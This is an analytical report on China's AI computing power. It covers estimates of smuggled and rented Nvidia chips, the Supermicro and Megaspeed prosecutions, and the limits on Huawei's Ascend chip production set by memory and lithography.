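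Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, sees evidence that China is putting more weight on efficiency and adoption, and less on having the largest model. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025 fits this description. It sets a target penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices of above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A three-month-old model is good enough for most of these targets because they measure use. Open-weight releases also support adoption, since a factory or hospital can run the model on its own machines and the developer does not have to supply the chips.

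This looks like redirection, but chip controls are probably only part of the cause. China has long tried to spread new technology through its manufacturing industry, and a government worried about productivity would promote AI in factories even if it had unlimited H200s. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, also have more ambitious goals than those in the plan, and still train very large models and compare them with the best American ones.

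China also needs compute for widespread adoption. Training a model uses many chips for a few months, but running it for hundreds of millions of people uses chips every day. If an efficient model needs a third as much computing power per answer but its users ask for five times as many answers, total demand rises by two thirds. AI agents make such an increase more likely because they can work continuously for hours on a single task. The H20, which Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, was well suited to running models.

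## Smuggled and rented AI chips in China

Chinese companies still use many of the AI chips that U.S. export controls bar them from buying. Smugglers bring some into China. Chinese companies rent time on others in foreign data centers, which American law has mostly allowed. By one published set of estimates, smuggling and renting together roughly double the computing power available to Chinese companies. These estimates are very rough, and the plausible range for smuggling alone is the equivalent of about 300,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

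### Diversion and resale

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) divides smuggling into two steps. Diversion takes a chip out of its authorized supply chain, for example when a company in Malaysia orders servers for its own use and forwards them to China. Resale gets the chip to the company that will use it, usually through a broker in China. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so counting chips at either one should give about the same total.

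*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main ways smugglers divert chips to China. Some set up shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. Others run a real cloud company that buys thousands of chips from a server maker or directly from Nvidia, keeps some and sends the rest to China. An inspector who visits such a company will find working servers, which makes it harder to notice that others are missing.

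Selling a smuggled chip is legal inside China because the ban is American and China has no equivalent. The United States may blacklist a trader who openly sells H100s in Shenzhen, but the Chinese police have no reason to intervene. The legal risk falls mostly on people who buy the chips or falsify shipping documents in countries such as the United States and Singapore.

Sellers in China can advertise controlled chips, which helps researchers estimate how many are for sale. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though several sellers may have been advertising the same chips and some may have had none.

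### Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025

Epoch AI collected allegations of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and news reports. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this total: servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and chips missing from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The total also excludes any undetected smuggling.

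Epoch AI tries to correct for both problems in its diversion estimate. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain numbers. A single calculation with middle values shows how it works. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 100 percent of the Supermicro servers and 0 to 100 percent of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the other cases gives 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes the allegations are about 80 percent accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. If journalists and investigators have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be four times as large, or about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

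The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At 1,600 chips each, 75 sellers would sell 120,000. Some companies smuggle chips themselves instead of buying from these sellers, so Epoch AI assumes that the sellers handle about 82 percent of the chips, which raises the total to 146,000. A few very large sellers could make the total much higher. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

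Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. It is closer to the resale figure, even though resale has less weight, because both methods produce a few very high results that pull up the averages.

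Averaging also narrows the interval, since an overestimate by one method often cancels an underestimate by the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than either method's own. This narrowing is reasonable only if the two methods make independent errors, but they share several cases and both depend on what journalists found, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

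### Why the detection rate matters most

The table repeats the simple diversion calculation, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80 percent down to 10 percent | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Accuracy of the allegations | 61 to 94 percent | 470,000 to 720,000 |
| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | None to all | 430,000 to 790,000 |

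Varying the assumed detection rate alone produces almost all of Epoch AI's published interval for chip diversion, while each of the other two assumptions changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

Epoch AI has little direct evidence for this rate. Its median of 25 percent draws on estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects the rate to be higher than for drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. With an upper limit of 60 percent, the lowest estimate in the table would be about 255,000.

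The rate may be toward the upper end of the range because it is the share of chips detected, and a scheme worth billions of dollars is harder to hide than one worth a few thousand. If investigators have already found the largest schemes, the undiscovered ones could be numerous and still account for few chips. However, a large case can stay secret for a long time. The US government blocked Supermicro's shipments to one suspicious buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public, and similar investigations may be under way.

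Even a very large smuggling scheme would account for a small share of Nvidia's sales. The company often sells through several intermediaries and expected to sell more than 6 million AI chips in 2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled that year, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's expected sales.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

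CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, added an estimate for 2025 and put the total for both years at 452,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table uses Epoch AI's recalculation of these figures, which differs slightly from the originals.

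| Estimate | 2024 chips | 2024 H100e | 2025 chips | 2025 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch AI counts 24 percent more chips than CNAS in 2024 and 30 percent more than ChinaTalk in 2025. It also assumes that the average chip was more powerful. For 2024, it estimates that about 83 percent of the smuggled chips belonged to Nvidia's H100 generation and most of the rest were older A100s, while CNAS puts the H100 generation's share at 67 percent. For 2025, it assumes that about half were from the newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s. Good evidence supports this assumption. The Financial Times found the B200 widely available in China that year, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme shipped B200s from April.

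The similar results are only weak confirmation because the estimates share assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of chips each seller handles. The results also depend heavily on single cases. After news of the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### The gap in Malaysian trade records

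Trade statistics offer a way to check for smuggling without guessing what share of it is detected. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because a smuggler would want to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but would have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, which does not enforce the American ban.

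Legal trade can also produce a mismatch between import and export records. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they expect the goods to go. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a Hong Kong trader who then sells it to a mainland company, China may count it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may not contain AI chips.

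The recorded flow into Malaysia is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, 366 percent more than a year earlier. But Malaysia was also building its own large data centers, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e. If Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, the figure might be only 90,000. Either figure is large for a route through a single country, so total smuggling is very unlikely to have been only a few tens of thousands of H100e. The gap cannot show whether the total was closer to 300,000 or 1.6 million. Adding this estimate to the 282,000 in public allegations could count many of the same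 servers twice.

C4ADS (2026) found far less when it searched shipment records for mentions of restricted Nvidia chips. It identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million, or less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low. Smugglers have good reason not to name banned chips on customs forms, and some have labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

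### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

From April to July 2025, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China. If tighter rules push buyers toward smugglers, black-market sales should have risen during those months. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* says the Financial Times found that Chinese sellers handled at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in that period. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or the equivalent of 44,000 H100s. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million.

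Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the ban, China imported nearly 1.5 million of the chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100e. That averages 300,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, a quarter over roughly five quarters. The smuggled chips could therefore have replaced the lost H20s in rated compute. But there were only 8 percent as many smuggled chips as H20s, so they were a poor replacement for running models, which depends more on memory.

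It is unclear how much of the $1 billion was due to the ban. Nobody made a similar count for the months before, and the most popular chip, the B200, was illegal to sell to China whether or not the H20 was allowed. Blackwell chips also became widely available in 2025, which would have attracted buyers anyway. Epoch AI assumed the largest sellers could handle more chips during the ban, so its estimates can't settle the question either.

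Reported prices do not show a sudden rush of buyers. In two cases reported in 2024, banned chips sold for about 28 percent and 100 percent above the normal price. An industry executive told The Economist in June 2025 that the markup was 30 to 50 percent. If many new buyers had entered the market while supply stayed the same, markups should have risen. Either smugglers increased supply as quickly as demand grew, or the ban brought in fewer buyers than the sales figures suggest.

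Buyers had a strong reason to use smugglers even before the ban. China paid almost $18 billion for its H20s, or about $82,000 per H100e. The smuggled chips that the Financial Times found cost about $23,000 per H100e, including the markup. A company that mainly wanted to train models was much better off with a smuggled Blackwell than a legal H20, as long as it could get the chip working.

The best evidence that the H20 ban affected smuggling is that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall at first when Washington agreed in July to allow the chip again. Epoch AI does not know whether demand recovered after Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20. The ban probably pushed some buyers to smugglers for a few months, but the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 also reflects the arrival of better chips.

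### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers to China. They allege that the men sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and that brokers sent most of them on to Chinese customers. In the original indictment, prosecutors traced about $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's compliance staff.

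Prosecutors expanded the case on December 8, 2026, by charging a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, in a new indictment described in the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao helped pay for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and coordinated their shipment to China, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026). One alleged recipient was a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

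| Person or company | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Supermicro co-founder | Conspired to divert servers | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang, former head of its Taiwan office | Conspired to divert servers | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun, contractor and broker | Conspired to divert servers | Pleaded guilty in October |
| Shuwei Shao, Chinese executive | Financed and coordinated purchases for Megaspeed | Fugitive |
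| Megaspeed, cloud company | Facilitated smuggling to China | Under criminal investigation and blacklisted, but not a defendant |

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it much more likely that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove the charges against the others or the alleged total of $2.5 billion. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the new indictment does not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

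Epoch AI based its figure for Megaspeed on a discrepancy that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's inspectors counted servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at its sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China, but Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none did.

The December indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case as separate because they appeared to have different suppliers, but some of the Supermicro servers may have gone through Megaspeed. In the most extreme case, where the Supermicro figure already included all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the total from public allegations would fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000. The new charges do not show how large any overlap is.

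The Megaspeed case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (US Department of Commerce, 2026). In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed and six affiliates until November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the delay had become a source of frustration in Washington. Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026).

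A shortage of enforcement resources may be part of the reason. CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably earned about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls.

Other prosecutions suggest that the trade extended beyond two networks. Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The nine reportedly include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees. American authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

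These cases may have reduced smuggling in 2026, but none of the estimates covers that year. The November reports that Chinese intermediaries supplying Russia were running out of Nvidia chips are a weak sign of a decline. Arrests are a poor measure because they can rise when smuggling increases or when investigators get better at finding it.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia or Japan does not import them. Until November 2026, American law generally allowed such rentals as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose, so companies have had little need to hide them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips provide about 37,500 H100e of computing power, almost as much as all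 the smuggled chips the Financial Times found during the H20 ban.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e abroad, more than they get from any other source.

| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
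| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

These sources add up to about 2.8 million H100e, or a seventh of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A separate ChinaTalk analysis also arrived at about 2.8 million, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Its author did not see the first estimate until both were complete, but says the agreement could be a coincidence. The agreement also doesn't show how much of the total is smuggled or rented.

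The figure for rented compute is the least certain in the table. ChinaTalk started with known projects, the largest being a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts known rentals by Chinese companies at about 670,000 H100e. Her upper limit of 9 million is everything left for rent worldwide after subtracting chips that cloud companies don't own and those reserved for leading American laboratories. She thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but King is not aware of any that tell the US government how much compute they rent to Chinese companies in total.

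The November 2026 rule now covers the largest deals. Tencent's deal is roughly 50 times the size at which a supplier needs a license. But a company could still rent smaller amounts from several data centers.

Under the new rules, chips sent to the five countries named in November do not need a license if they are for businesses headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). This exemption may leave a gap for Chinese-owned companies based in the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some of these companies had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)). Whether such companies can use the exemption will depend largely on how strictly the Commerce Department checks who owns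 them.

### What buyers give up

With a markup of 30 to 50 percent, a fixed budget buys 23 to 33 percent fewer chips. That is a modest penalty for a company as rich as ByteDance, and a much smaller markup than Russian buyers face, who pay double for servers. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests they were not very scarce at the time.

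Getting technical support for smuggled chips is a bigger problem. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it services only authorized products and that building data centers from smuggled ones makes no technical or economic sense. Nvidia has an interest in discouraging smuggling, but large clusters do need regular repairs and software updates, and one failed chip can interrupt a training job that uses thousands. An owner can keep spare servers, at extra cost, or hire independent engineers, though ChinaTalk is unsure how well they can replace Nvidia's. Megaspeed now faces a similar problem with its legally purchased equipment, because blacklisted companies struggle to get parts and updates.

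Large clusters are also hard to assemble from small deliveries. One Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so one unusually large black-market order would be enough for a similar model, but a cluster of 100,000 would take fifty such orders. Large orders also attract attention. After one order for 2,400 H100s, Nvidia staff made a mandatory visit to check that the buyer had installed them properly.

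Rented chips avoid most of these problems, since the owner can buy them legally and get Nvidia's support. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip, almost twice the average price of the smuggled chips in the Financial Times investigation, but cloud rent normally includes the building, electricity and maintenance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use foreign data centers for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is probably too pessimistic, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center.

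Moving the training data abroad is slow but possible. After months of preparation, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, about 4.8 petabytes in total, to train a model on rented servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. A more serious weakness of renting is that Washington can still restrict the chips after the customer has signed the contract. Many Chinese customers have reserved computing power in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, but the November rule gives data centers that already exceed the limit only 90 days to obtain a license.

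## China's effort to replace foreign AI chips

The US government can cut off chips that Chinese companies import or rent, but it has much less control over chips made in Chinese factories. Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, is nearly doubling its output in 2026, to about 1.5 million chips. Together they will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or got through smuggling.

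### How an AI chip is made, and where the controls apply

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. The logic dies do the calculations. A factory prints their circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, a process called lithography, and finer printing fits more transistors into the same area. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies and running wires through the stack. A packaging company mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with thousands of fine wires that carry data between them.

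| Step | Main Chinese companies | What the controls restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | Advanced lithography machines, and orders from foreign factories such as TSMC |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | Imports of HBM, and some of the tools for making it |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Fairly little, since most bonding and alignment tools remain legal to sell |

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It uses older machines that print a layer in several passes, which takes longer and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Epoch AI does not expect China to succeed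 in producing such machines until after 2030.

Defects are the other problem, because they fall roughly at random on a wafer and a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that produces working phone chips 70 percent of the time would produce working 800-square-millimeter dies only 12 percent of the time. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the smaller size would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 percent, and each wafer would yield over three times as many good dies.

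This probably explains why the new 950 is weaker than the older 910C. The 950's rated output is about half that of an H100, compared with three-quarters for the 910C. McGuire thought the decline might mean that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier dies.

### How 1.5 million chips become 880,000 H100e

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each memory source could supply with memory. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR uses a slower kind of memory than the 950DT, which uses HBM. The last column multiplies Epoch AI's estimated number of chips by the rated output per chip.

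| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

Huawei's production totals 870,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's average chip has 6.6 times the computing power. Nvidia's total computing power is therefore about 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. If Huawei doubled its production without improving its chips, Nvidia would still produce about 13 times as much computing power.

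The chip numbers are uncertain, especially for smuggled memory, but even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent. Its share of useful computing power is probably lower than the chips' ratings imply. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 76 percent.

Huawei's chips are also getting more expensive. Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT would cost $20,000. Per dollar, it would then offer less than a third of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 but the same memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor). Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) puts the price above 250,000 yuan ($37,255). At that price, the 950DT offers about a sixth of the B300's computing power per dollar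 and half its bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR has the same logic dies but costs a little over 80,000 yuan, so most of the price difference must come from the memory.

### The stockpiles

Huawei relied largely on foreign parts for its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of the export controls. The study puts Huawei's shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even at two dies per chip, those shipments would have used only 2.6 million dies, fewer than TSMC made. SMIC also made some Ascend dies in those years, but Huawei's shipments are poor evidence of how many.

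China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was a result of slow rulemaking. The United States announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in between. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so these deliveries were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei shipped in all of 2025. China accumulated about 13 million stacks in total.

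Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Chips with foreign memory make up a third of Huawei's output this year and about two-fifths of its computing power. Only 16 percent of this year's chips use Chinese HBM. Most of the growth since 2025 comes from the 950PR, which Huawei designed to work without HBM.

With that design, the 950PR is good at processing a user's prompt, which mostly takes calculation, but less suited to generating the answer, which depends more on memory speed. It moves data at only 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei therefore saves its scarce HBM for chips that will generate answers or train models.

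### Why memory is the limit now, and what replaces it by 2028

China's supply of HBM depends mainly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures in which CXMT starts 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It takes about five months to turn a wafer into part of a finished chip, so much of the capacity CXMT adds in 2026 will not produce chips until 2027. Huawei also has to share this memory with other Chinese chip designers.

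Epoch AI's next calculation counts only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM, which is why the gap is much larger than 25 times.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the two multiplied) | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is memory. By 2028 it will have much more memory, but will pair it with processors much weaker than Nvidia's. Under this scenario, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, when foreign stockpiles and slower memory are helping it produce chips.

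Part of the shift comes from Nvidia's plans, which may change. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028 will have 256 gigabytes of memory, though Nvidia originally planned about 1,000. If the chip had 512 gigabytes, the same memory supply would be enough for only half as many chips, and the total gap would be closer to 50 times than 100. The gap also depends on the measure used. In memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, so Huawei catches up more in running models than in training them.

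Huawei plans for its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so nearly all of the improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the risk of defects. At that performance, the 970 would roughly match Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

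Huawei's September 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 chip for the end of 2027, but the company now plans to launch a version called the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 times the 950's bandwidth (ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026)).

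Even with the earlier date, China may not have solved its memory problem. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites an investigation by The Information, which reported that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find it themselves. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of recent HBM at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year before. If each unit holds 36 gigabytes, a 960DT needs eight, which would cost about $32,000. Few companies could find and pay for enough memory for tens of thousands of chips.

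Smuggling more HBM would raise Huawei's output, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but still less than Nvidia is making now.

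Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies so that a chip can hold more transistors without finer printing. China has decades of experience in chip packaging, which includes stacking, and can still buy most of the tools. Phone chips come first because their dies are smaller, and one defective die can ruin a whole stack. If 70 percent of small dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. With dies of 800 square millimeters, about 1 percent of stacks will. The first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips with much denser circuits.

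### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in a single rack. SemiAnalysis explains that each Ascend has a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei uses about five times as many, so its whole system is more powerful.

Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster also needs far more electricity than Nvidia's GB200 system, 559 kilowatts against 145, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. It uses 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. China has plenty of power, so it can probably tolerate this, but chips are harder to spare. Linking chips lets a large model run across many of them, but doesn't increase the total computing power that Huawei can produce.

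The next system, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. All the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects this year would fill only 39 such systems. At this size, Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed connection to every other. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in the full system, and data traveling between distant chips must share busier links. More chips also require more switches and optical parts, which can fail.

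Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's suit this arrangement because their experts can be spread over hundreds of chips, and the messages between them are often so small that slower links matter less. But performance depends heavily on software that keeps most traffic local, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei has not published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well its largest systems work.

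### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows some of the results of this production. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that, how much power the servers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips. Spinning fans and, at one building, water vapor suggested that three of them were operating by August 2026.

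These three buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined capacity of 81,000 H100e. That is 15 times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI, but only 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

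Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100 chips by early 2028. This would be a 1.7-fold increase in eighteen months. The world's AI compute would increase about sixfold in the same period if it kept growing at its recent rate.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another, larger data center in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, has 123,000 H100e, only about 11 percent as much as Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027, but the increase would take the equivalent of 30 percent of Huawei's 2026 output.

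The size of the largest sites matters mainly for training the largest models, and says little about national totals.

### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese products that decades of industrial policy had not, because they could lose access to foreign chips at any time. Chinese equipment makers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, 25 percent in 2024, and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. At least nine of them have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips.

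China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014 and 2015, the government began its largest program, which has since provided an estimated $150 billion of public money. The government wanted domestic factories to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent. Huawei also had reason to look for alternatives, because SK Hynix says it has not supplied the company since 2020.

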